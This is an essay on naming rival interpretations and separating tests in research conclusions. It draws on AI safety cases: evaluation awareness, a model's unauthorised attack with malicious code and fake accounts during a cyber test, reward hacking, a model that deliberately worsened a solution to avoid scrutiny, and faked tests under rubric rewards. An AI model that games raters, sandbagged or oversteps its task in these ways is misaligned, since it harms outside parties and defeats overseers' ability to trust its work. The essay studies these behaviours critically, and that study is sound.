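# Naming Rival Readings, and the Tests That Would Separate Them, in Research Conclusions

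## What it means to name rival readings and a test between them

When researchers who disagree would each explain a paper's result differently, the author can use the conclusion to state these rival readings, or competing interpretations, and describe an experiment or future observation that would favour one over the other. A camp is a group of researchers who share a reading and would defend it. It is easier for an author to word a conclusion so loosely that nobody objects to it, or so agreeably that each camp finds its own view there.

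### One result, three conclusions

Suppose a company tests a language model on a set of questions that tempt it to deceive the person asking. The model gives deceptive answers to 20% of them before safety training and 4% after. Two camps accept these figures but interpret them differently. One holds that the training removed the tendency to deceive (reading A). The other holds that the model learned to recognise tests and now behaves well on them, but still has the old tendency elsewhere (reading B).

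A vague conclusion to the paper might run:

> Safety training had an encouraging effect on the deception test set, although the result needs careful interpretation and more work remains.

A flattering one:

> The fall from 20% to 4% bears out both the case for investing in safety training and long-standing warnings that a model's behaviour depends on the test setting.

And an explicit one:

> The deception rate fell from 20% to 4%. Either training removed the tendency to deceive (A), or the model learned to recognise test questions (B). Rewriting the questions to look like ordinary use would help to decide between A and B. If A is right, the trained model should deceive on about 4% of the rewritten questions. If B is right, the rate should return to about 20%.

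No later finding could count against the vague conclusion, so neither camp has a reason to dispute it. The flattering conclusion has more content, but a reader from camp A will take away the first sentence and a reader from camp B the second. It leaves out how much of the fall each cause explains, which is what the camps disagree about. Signing the explicit conclusion carries a risk that signing the other two doesn't, because a rate of 19% on the rewritten questions would publicly embarrass camp A, and a rate of 5% would embarrass camp B.

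The real rate might well land in between. Suppose the model also deceived on 20% of the rewritten questions before safety training, and call the trained model's percentage on them *r*. Then (20 − *r*) / (20 − 4) is the share of the improvement that carries over to ordinary-looking use. All of it carries over at *r* = 4, half at *r* = 12, where each camp is partly right, and none at *r* = 20. Rewriting a question can change how often a model deceives on it, so the 20% assumption can only be checked by running the earlier model on the rewritten set.

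### The terms

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence does not decide between two or more explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both. *Underdetermination in Science* adds that the inference runs only from explanation to evidence. A passenger who knows of a signal failure will expect a late train, but a passenger who sees only that the train is late cannot tell why. Similarly, anyone who accepted reading B would expect a low rate on the test set, but reading B cannot be inferred from the low rate.

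Philosophers call underdetermination transient when more data would settle the matter, and permanent when no possible data would. The invented result looks like the transient kind, since someone could easily rewrite the questions and collect more data. Philosophers have long disputed whether science contains serious cases of the permanent kind.

A separating test is an experiment or future observation for which the rival readings give different predictions. Many sensible experiments don't meet this definition. If the company wrote 500 more questions in the style of the old ones, both camps would expect a rate near 4%, so the result would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help settle the dispute. AI models make a similar mistake when they treat evidence that fits both readings as support for one. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 noticed a file named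 CLAUDE.md in a software repository and often inferred that the repository's maintainer was an AI agent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, judged the inference invalid because a human who codes with AI assistants would leave the same file.

Almost every separating test depends on an auxiliary assumption, a background claim that a reading needs before it predicts anything. The rewritten questions separate A from B only if the model takes them for ordinary use. If it recognises them as tests too, reading B also predicts 4%, and supporters of B can blame the rewriting for a result that seemed to refute their reading. Checking this assumption is itself a research problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Souly and Kirk, 2026) measures how reliably models tell tests from real use. It found that an apparently minor choice, which model generated the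 "real use" transcripts, accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change the ranking of the models under study. Prompts that helped one model detect tests well sometimes left another no better than chance.

A crux is a question whose answer would change what at least one side believes about the main dispute. The trained model's rate on rewritten questions is a crux for camp A if a rate of 20% would make its members give up reading A. A test can separate two readings in principle without being a crux for anyone, because people may have other reasons for their view.

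Strategic equivocation is wording a conclusion so that opposed camps each take it as support, in order to win their approval. The flattering conclusion is an example if its author chose the wording for that purpose. An author who had not thought about the disagreement might write the same two sentences, so the text alone does not show whether the equivocation was strategic. A trained model can equivocate strategically without a conscious plan, if training strengthened the habit because it won approval.

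A faked test is one that an author includes to look honest, even though it could not separate the readings or nobody would ever run it. "Further evaluation under realistic conditions would clarify the matter" is too vague to separate anything. A proposal to trace every computation behind every answer might separate A from B in principle, but no laboratory would carry it out. The 500 extra questions would also be a faked test if the author knew that both camps expected the same result and offered them for show.

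### Why the question arises for AI

AI models now do a good deal of the research on AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discussed this in a letter to the prime minister that it published on 30 November 2026. Inc. Russia reports that, according to the letter, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. Those figures cover AI research in general. Giving AI agents a growing share of the work is a leading proposal for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

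The work that comes back is hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could yield persuasive and badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent sabotages the work, because alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about the parts that experiments can check. Carlsmith notes that in ordinary science, people can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. In conceptual work they can mostly only think about it, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way. The invented result is near the border between the two. Counting deceptive answers is easy, but why the count fell is a matter of opinion until somebody names a test. A good test moves the dispute toward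 experiment, where evaluation works better.

When no direct check exists, a developer may use expert opinion as a training signal instead. A rater is a person or model whose judgement of a text becomes the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. With a rubric reward, a program or judging model scores the text against a list of weighted criteria, such as two points for stating a rival explanation and three for proposing an experiment. Researchers have already experimented with training on such rewards. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

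Reward hacking is common where people have looked for it, though the rate varies greatly between models. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*, a Bulgarian news report from December 2026, cites a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan that put the rate at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests took unintended or forbidden shortcuts, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. AISI adds that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive. An overseer could check the models' actions in those tests against explicit rules, but a rater has no comparable rule for judging whether a paragraph of conclusions is candid.

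A developer has good reason to choose raters from opposed camps, since a panel from camp A alone would teach the model to write for camp A. Suppose one rater from each camp scores conclusions out of 10, and the reward is the average. A conclusion that argues for reading A might get 9 from camp A's rater and 3 from the other, for an average of 6. The flattering conclusion might get 8 from both. If the developer instead used the lower score as the reward, to avoid slighting either side, the gap would widen to 8 against 3. Under either rule, a conclusion that both raters can endorse scores higher than one that takes a side, whatever the evidence supports.

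The explicit conclusion can do well under the same scoring, because each rater finds their own reading fairly stated. Raters who notice and mark down flattery would push a model away from the second conclusion and towards the third. But they would be rewarding what they can see on the page, and a rater with twenty minutes cannot easily tell whether the proposed test would work or whether anyone intends to run it.

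### The same dispute in real results

The invented result closely resembles a real one from 2026. In July, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people or organisations. To see how general the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

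Two readings of that drop appeared on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised an evaluation. These match readings A and B in the invented example, though the numbers differ and Anthropic and AISI are more tentative than the invented camps.

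AISI's data partly support both readings. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct rather than its skill, in only 2% of samples, while the newer Claude models raised it far more often. In a related experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues read Opus 5.5's reasoning by hand and found that such suspicions generally led it not to attack. These findings favour camp B. But when the newer Claude models held back, they mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Camp A would expect this, but a model that had spotted an alignment test might well write the same thing, so this does little to separate the readings. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

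The problem predates these models. A digest of research from the previous year, *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), had already reported that a training method called deliberative alignment greatly reduced scheming, but that the gains came partly from models recognising evaluations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which AISI published on 2 December 2026, makes the problem harder to set aside. It reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 repeats the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It also reports OpenAI's finding that AI agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they learned that they were being monitored, which complicates all such counts.

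The 96% does not establish reading B. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway, a property that cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internals and, in 43% of transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Camps A and B would need that estimate. The 96% does weaken the auxiliary assumption behind the proposed test, since a model that suspects an evaluation almost every time may suspect one in the rewritten questions too.

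Some developers check for this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The levels were consistent except in one evaluation, on attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. This comparison checks the assumption but does not itself separate the readings, because it counts remarks about testing rather than bad behaviour, and because, as the report acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model spoke of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

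A person or a model writing up such a result can choose any of the three styles of conclusion. The explicit style, which names both readings and a test between them, raises two questions. The first is whether authors who use it are more likely than others to be honest about what the evidence leaves open. The second is whether a model that learned from raters' approval could write the same paragraph, with A, B and two predicted rates, when the test would not separate the readings or nobody would ever run it.

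## The case that it marks honest underdetermination

For more than a century, researchers have recommended writing down rival explanations and saying what would decide between them. The best-known advocates offered this as a discipline for the researcher. Whether readers can also treat it as a sign of the author's honesty is a separate question.

### Chamberlin, Popper and Platt

The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned in "The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses" (1890) that a researcher who thinks of an explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and begins to notice the facts that suit it and pass over the others. Chamberlin did not regard this as deliberate dishonesty. His remedy was to consider every reasonable explanation the researcher could think of, so that none became the favourite. More than one of these explanations could be true. Old river valleys, glaciers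 and movements of the earth's crust might all have helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes, and the geologist's job was to work out how much each contributed. The invented deception result could also have several causes that each contributed to it.

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, emphasised what a theory rules out. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the sun would bend passing starlight, and if astronomers had seen no bending during the 1919 eclipse, that would have counted heavily against it. Popper contrasted Einstein's theory with Alfred Adler's psychology, which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. An Adlerian could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it as easily as a man who jumps in to save the child. Popper concluded that theorists have to state beforehand which observations would refute their theories, because afterwards a defender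 can nearly always rescue a theory with an extra assumption. The vague conclusion about the deception test has the same fault as Adler's psychology.

In "Strong Inference", published in *Science* in 1964, the biophysicist John Platt turned these ideas into a routine:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment, or several, whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of the hypotheses, as nearly as possible.
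3. Carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result.
4. Go back to the start with new or narrower hypotheses about whatever remains possible.

Platt thought that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other fields because their researchers did this systematically. He also suggested asking anyone who presents a theory, "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" An author who ends a paper with two readings and a test that would separate them has answered that question and completed the first two steps, though somebody still has to carry out the third.

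### From good method to a sign of honesty

Naming a test exposes the author to a limited risk of being wrong. An author who writes the explicit conclusion has not bet on reading A or reading B, so a rate of 20% on the rewritten questions would count against A without showing that the author was wrong. The author has claimed only that A predicts about 4%, that B predicts about 20%, and that the truth lies at one of those figures or between them. A rate of 45% would show that the author had missed something important. Adding "I think A is about 70% likely" would increase the risk. Taking these risks is a sign of honesty only if the author does not already know the result, somebody is able and willing to run the test, and a mistake would harm the author in some way, such as by damaging a reputation for good judgement.

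A named test also lets each camp check whether the author has stated its view fairly. Everyone in camp B might accept "The model learned to recognise tests" until they see the prediction attached to it. A member might then object that the camp would have predicted 12%, not a full return to 20%. Readers learn more about the disagreement from that correction than they would from more paraphrase. This check works only if members of the camp read the text and agree closely enough for one prediction to represent them. If half of camp B expects 12% and the other half 20%, the author needs three readings. An author who wants to make a camp look foolish can also attribute to it the prediction of its most extreme member.

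The remaining argument is that naming a test helps readers who belong to neither camp. A minister or journal editor may have no idea whether training removed a model's tendency to deceive, but can still see that 4% and 20% are different predictions, ask what rewriting the questions would require, and find out a year later whether anyone did it. This works only if checking the test is easier than settling the dispute. In the invented example, part of the checking is easy, but judging whether the model would mistake the rewritten questions for ordinary use is much harder, and a reader who can't judge that has to rely on someone who can.

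### The objection from history

Critics have long complained that real science seldom follows Platt's routine. E. M. Hafner and Susan Presswood answered Platt in 1965 with a history of research on the weak nuclear force, which causes some radioactive decay. Physics was one of Platt's model fields, but this history was untidy. In 1953, an experiment on the decay of helium-6 seemed to show which mathematical form the force took. A few years later, theorists proposed a form that contradicted that result. Two of them, Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann, suggested that the experiment was wrong, and later measurements supported them. Anyone who had followed Platt's steps in 1953 would have excluded the right hypothesis. William O'Donohue and Jeffrey Buchanan added in 2001 that Platt had not shown that fast-moving fields use his method more than slow ones do.

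A defender can concede all of this, because Platt's claim was about how quickly fields progress, while the claim about honesty concerns what an author's wording reveals. The helium-6 episode helps the defender a little, because the physicists could point to the measurement that counted against them, and other laboratories could repeat it. But the concession weakens the defence. If experiments usually shift the odds rather than exclude a hypothesis, a camp that gets an unwelcome result has a respectable excuse for keeping its view, and an author who has named a test risks less by doing so.

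### Three explanations of why writing out steps helps

Language models often do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Researchers disagree about what this shows. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) sorts their views into three hypotheses that make different predictions.

| Hypothesis | What mainly produces the reasoning | What should happen if it is right |
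|---|---|---|
| H1 | Internal ("latent") states of the model, which the written steps report only in part | Altering the relevant internal states changes the reasoning, even when the written steps are absent or misleading |
| H2 | The written steps themselves | Altering a relevant written step changes the answer, and the model's commitment to an answer follows the text |
| H0 | Extra computation, whatever form it takes | Other procedures that use as much computation bring most of the same gain |

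The usual experiment compares a model's answers with and without written steps. It can't separate H2 from H0, because a model that writes more also computes more. An earlier experiment that Wang cites came closer by replacing the intermediate text with meaningless filler. On some tasks, the models kept much of the gain, as H0 predicts.

Wang sets three conditions for a design that could distinguish between the hypotheses. It must vary the written steps, the internal states and the amount of computation separately. It must pair each targeted change with a control that uses the same amount of computation but lacks the feature under study. Researchers must also state in advance which pattern of results would support each hypothesis and count against at least one rival.

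Suppose a model adding up a bill writes "17 + 25 = 42" on the way to the total. To test H2, researchers could change the 42 to 52 and see whether the total rises by 10. As a control, they could make an equally long change to a remark irrelevant to the sum. If the total changes with the figure but not with the remark, H2 gains support. A similar pair of trials would alter the model's internal states. An unaltered baseline and a trial that only adds computation would make six conditions in all, the same number as in Wang's minimal design. Without the computation-only trial, a supporter of H0 could attribute every gain to extra computation, and that claim would go untested.

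The title shows that Wang favours H1, but the text is more cautious. Wang recommends H1 as the default working hypothesis without claiming that it holds for every task, and names results that would weaken or overturn that default, such as a series of experiments, matched for computation, in which altering the written steps had more effect than altering the internal states, or a series in which extra computation alone recovered the gains now credited to internal states. So an author can name rival readings and a test between them without pretending to be neutral. Wang also asks other researchers to report which outcome would count against the hypothesis they prefer.

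The paper's experiments cover eight groups of tasks. Wang named an expected winner for six, and it came first in each, by 1.9 to 3.4 points of accuracy at matched cost. Methods that work on internal states won on ordinary school mathematics. Methods that work on written steps won where the task forced the model to follow a visible plan, and extra computation won on problems that benefit from a long search. Neither of the two mixed groups had a clear winner.

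That is good evidence for an account of which explanation applies where, but weaker evidence for H1 as the default, which depends partly on how much of what models do counts as "ordinary". The account also makes H1 easier to shield from contrary results. If written steps won on some new task, a defender could decide that the task had been of the visible-plan type. Wang makes a similar complaint about H0, which explains too little if its supporters can redescribe every gain as the effect of a bigger budget. Classifying each new task before seeing the results, as Wang did with these eight, would prevent defenders of H1 from reclassifying it afterwards.

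### Did Mythos 5 know that its target was real?

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked a real developer's project during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The model's written reasoning contains support for both readings. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the model judged that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably real. Yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

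One reading was that the model attacked because it did not realise that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If so, telling it the truth should stop the attacks, but doing so should make little difference if something else drove them.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran this test in a replay of the incident. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated, for example, that the target's account was older than the exercise, had turned up through a chance keyword match and was not an authorised target, and that an attack would affect real people. The researchers then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly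 about the developer who maintained the project. A simulator responded to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run, counting preparation as well as attempts. The number fell, to 3 runs out of 25, only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

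This counts heavily against the simplest version of the mistake reading, that the model merely lacked the information. Several other readings survive:

- **It did not believe what it was told.** With all 16 clarifications in place, the model said more and more often, as its attack went on, that the maintainer was simulated. The events of the runs gave it little reason to. Another model, which the researchers used to judge the evidence, found that it pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and towards one in a single run.
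- **It believed the clarifications and gave the harm too little weight.** Many attacking runs contain no reasoning about harm to real people at all. Across the models in the replay, such reasoning appeared in between 11% and 57% of attacking runs.
- **It treated whatever nobody had expressly forbidden as allowed.** The fall to 3 runs in 25 fits this reading. It also fits disbelief, since a model that takes the maintainer for a fictional character can still obey an order to leave that character alone.
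- **It was following its own plan.** The edited summary kept the model's ranked list of next steps, which still included submitting code with a hidden payload. Deleting the attack from that list, while leaving out the explicit ban, would help to test this.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour a form of the first reading, which they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reached whichever conclusion let it carry on with its task. They found 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the answer "simulated". This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the maintainer was real, so even an impartially confused model would mostly err towards "simulated". The drift during the attack is stronger evidence, because the model's answers moved further from the truth without new evidence to justify the change.

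The replay really was simulated, so a model that recognised this would have been right to doubt the clarifications. Such doubt probably does not explain the result, because Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of runs whether the responses to its actions were simulated, although a model need not write down everything that influences it. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in only three models, including Mythos 5.

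Anthropic's own replay helps answer a different question, whether any capable model would have attacked in the same situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The situation alone evidently wasn't enough to cause the attack, but the replay doesn't show why Mythos 5 behaved differently.

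The replay is a better example of the practice than most. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts AISI's complaint in 2025 that many tests for scheming by AI models lacked hypotheses and control conditions. The replay has a hypothesis, and the runs without clarifications serve as a baseline. It could also have produced a sharp fall in attacks, which would have supported the view that a confusing exercise had misled the model and reflected worse on AISI, the exercise's host. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their evidence about the causes is indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. They are also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review, so readers who distrust AISI can wait for METR's view.

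### How much a named test should count

The position requires only that candid authors name a separating test more often than others do, not that everyone who names one is honest. Suppose that half of all authors are candid about what their evidence leaves open, and that 60% of the candid ones name a test, compared with 20% of the rest. Of every 100 authors, 30 candid ones and 10 others name a test. Finding a test therefore raises the chance that an author is candid from 50% to 75%, while finding none lowers it to about 33%, since 20 of the 60 authors without a test are candid.

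These figures are invented, and the position doesn't depend on them. Even with these figures, one named test in four comes from an author who is not candid, so the position leaves plenty of room for error. The inference also depends on candid authors naming tests more often than other authors do. If the others learned to name tests 60% of the time too, finding one would leave the reader's estimate at 50%.

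## The case that a trained model could fake it

Training on raters' approval could lead authors who aren't candid to name tests as often as candid authors do. The training would only have to make named tests more common, which it could do without making them better.

### How training selects the form

In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on approval, the model writes several conclusions to the same paper, say eight, and raters score each one. A program then makes the model more likely to write like the conclusions that scored above the group's average and less likely to write like the rest. The developer repeats this over thousands of papers. The adjustment is the same whatever made one conclusion score higher than another.

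Suppose the model at first names a test in two of its eight conclusions about the deception result. Raters like those two because they look candid and state each camp's view fairly. Training therefore makes named tests more common, as the developer hoped, until every conclusion has one. From then on, the raters can improve the tests only if they can tell good ones from bad ones.

Telling them apart reliably would often require running the experiments, and a developer who needs many thousands of scores is unlikely to pay for that. Developers who train models to propose research already face this problem. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to suggest ways to improve other models. Testing each suggestion would require training another model, so a separate model predicts the gain, and the reward depends on that prediction.

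The incentive to write good tests can become weak. Suppose that naming a test earns 3 points, and that raters examine one test in ten closely enough to spot a bad one, which then earns nothing. A model that always writes the easiest sentence that looks like a test averages 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points. A model that attempts a good test and succeeds half the time averages 3 × 0.95 = 2.85, only 0.15 more, and a minor side effect could cancel that advantage. For example, a precise test gives raters more to object to than a loose one. If such objections lose the second model 2 points in one conclusion out of ten, its average falls to 2.65, and training will favour the easy sentence. If raters examined every test closely, the easy sentence would earn nothing and the second model would still average 1.3.

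*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a general account of this process. Any practical reward gives the same score to outputs that differ in quality, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one that looks the same to the judge. Strong optimisation then moves a model towards whichever is easier to produce. Early in training, high scores usually go with real quality, so a developer who inspected only the first few hundred conclusions might see nothing wrong.

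### Four faked tests

The deception result offers several ways to write a test that looks right and isn't. One is to propose something nobody can do:

Retraining the model from scratch on text with every mention of AI evaluations removed would decide between A and B. If A is right, safety training should again lower the deception rate to about 4%. If B is right, the rate should stay near 20%, because the new model would not have learned what a test looks like.

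The readings make different predictions, so a rater who checked only the logic might give full marks. But nobody has such a body of text, and making one would mean finding every exam, quiz and trick question in a vast collection. The company would then have to train a large model from scratch to settle a question raised in one paragraph. Even that might not work, since a capable model could guess that a stilted question with an obvious temptation was a test. An honest author might use this to explain how A and B differ, but would say it was a thought experiment. Raters also need to know who has access to what, because a test that requires the company's training data is impossible for an outside author but perhaps routine for the company's own engineers.

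A vague test avoids that difficulty by committing to very little:

> Observing the model over a longer period of realistic use would help decide between A and B. The model should remain largely honest if A is right, and show signs of deception in some situations if B is right.

Suppose the model then deceives users 9% of the time. Camp A can point out that it was honest in 91% of cases, and camp B can point out that deception emerged. If camp A counts any rate up to 15% as "largely honest", and camp B counts any rate above 2% as a sign of deception, then any rate above 2% and up to 15% confirms both readings. The test also has no end date, so camp B can respond to a run of good behaviour by asking for the test to continue.

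A proposed test can be sound even if nobody intends to run it. It can repeat word for word the explicit conclusion's proposal to rewrite the questions. An author with the model, the questions and a few spare days could have run that test before publishing. Proposing it instead takes almost no effort and avoids the risk of an awkward result. Readers can't tell from the text whether this was the author's motive, because honest authors run out of time too, and people often suggest follow-up work that they never do. Unlike the infeasible and vague tests, this one is still useful to readers, because anyone with access to the model can run it. It misleads them about the author's commitment rather than about the evidence. When the author is an AI model, its job often ends when it hands in the text, so the people who assigned the work have to be the ones who intend to run the test.

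The last kind has an outcome that everyone already knows, or that bears on neither reading. This example does both:

> Asking the trained model whether deceiving people is acceptable would help decide between A and B. The model should say no if A is right, and defend deception or avoid the question if B is right.

A safety-trained model will almost certainly answer no. Reading B predicts the same answer, because a model that recognises tests would recognise this one. The author has given camp B a prediction its members would reject, so the expected "no" would seem to refute them. A model's answer can also differ from its behaviour, as AISI found when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident.

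Faking is harder to spot when only the author knows the result. If the author had already tried the rewritten questions and found a rate of 18%, but left that out and presented the test as an open question, readers would see the same paragraph that an honest author would write.

### Deliberate deception or a trained habit

A model that writes such sentences might be trying to mislead its raters. It might also have a habit that training strengthened because it scored well, with no intention behind it. Or it might be trying to propose a real test but lack the ability to design a better one.

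*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction. A coding model can learn to always skip the difficult checks on its program, which raises its score, without reasoning about how it is scored. A reward-seeking model has beliefs about its grader, the program or model that scores its work, and acts on them, so it may behave well for as long as it believes good behaviour is rewarded. Reward-seeking need not involve deceit, but it makes deliberate faking possible, since a model that tracks what its grader rewards can also track what its grader doesn't check. The paper recounts a case from Anthropic's Claude Mythos system card in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

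To measure reward-seeking, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. Telling it in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, who report their experiments in full in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), used invented documents instead. They took saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences swapped.

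Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it could not finish without the tool. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers saw a similar trend in harmless coding-style choices, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The model increasingly sided with its grader against users or developers, while its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less.

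These were unfinished versions of one model, and the trend appeared on only some tasks. Breaking a promise about a coding tool is also very different from inventing an experiment. Still, the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader wanted, after a training run that was not meant to teach it about honesty.

The same method could help show why a model names tests. Researchers could lead one copy of the model to believe that graders like named tests and users don't, and another copy to believe the reverse. If the first copy named many more tests, that would suggest reward-seeking. If both named the same number, the cause could be habit or real candour, and researchers would have to examine the tests themselves. The cause matters less to someone reading a single conclusion, because a vague test can't separate rival readings, whether or not the model meant to deceive.

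### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have rewarded a model for naming tests that would separate rival readings and then checked whether those tests would work. The argument that training would produce fake tests therefore relies on analogy with similar tasks.

The closest example is writing research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) took 6,872 research goals from published machine-learning papers, each with a rubric of ten items that a good plan should satisfy. A model wrote plans of up to 750 words, and a fixed copy of the same model graded them against the rubric, but nobody carried them out. Afterwards, 25 experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 new goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes set aside per comparison.

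The experts preferred the trained model's plans on soundness 72.5% of the time. Soundness included whether a plan considered competing hypotheses and proposed robust tests of them, so this result is the best available evidence against the case. Training on unexecuted plans seems to have improved their substance, at least as far as an expert can judge in 45 minutes. But the trained model won only 43.7% of comparisons on clarity about what to do and 36.4% on feasibility, which the experts judged mainly by whether a plan avoided unnecessary steps and complexity. So the plans became more thorough but harder to carry out, which is a milder form of the problem than proposing something impossible.

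Goel and colleagues also found that the rubric scores became a less reliable measure of quality. The training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps a stronger model's scores began to diverge from them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. To limit the problem, the researchers used the version from step 100.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports cruder tricks by a model trained to propose scientific ideas. A judging model compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper on the same question. Some proposals became very long, some stayed vague and generic, and others became highly specific but irrelevant. In the oddest cases, the model wrote a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge, which had the real abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning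 and awarded the point for the match. In a trial on 177 expert-labelled proposals, 15% of those that the simplest judge rewarded did not deserve it. A vague test could succeed with human raters in the same way. An expert who reads "a suitably realistic evaluation would settle this" may imagine a good evaluation and credit the author with it.

### What checklists reward

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent improvement from rubric training is real. They trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. In some runs, a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) marked which rubric criteria each answer met, and in others a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) did. Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in the training, served as a reference panel.

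At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the checker had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. If the checker newly credited ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejected four, the share would be 40%. Under the weak checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the model's apparent new gains were not real in the panel's view. Under the strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures may be underestimates, because a credit counted as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

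The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error. All three could let a faked test through.

| Checker's error | Share of wrong credits | How a faked test could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The rubric asks for an experiment and each reading's prediction. The author gives the experiment and only reading A's prediction, and gets full credit. |
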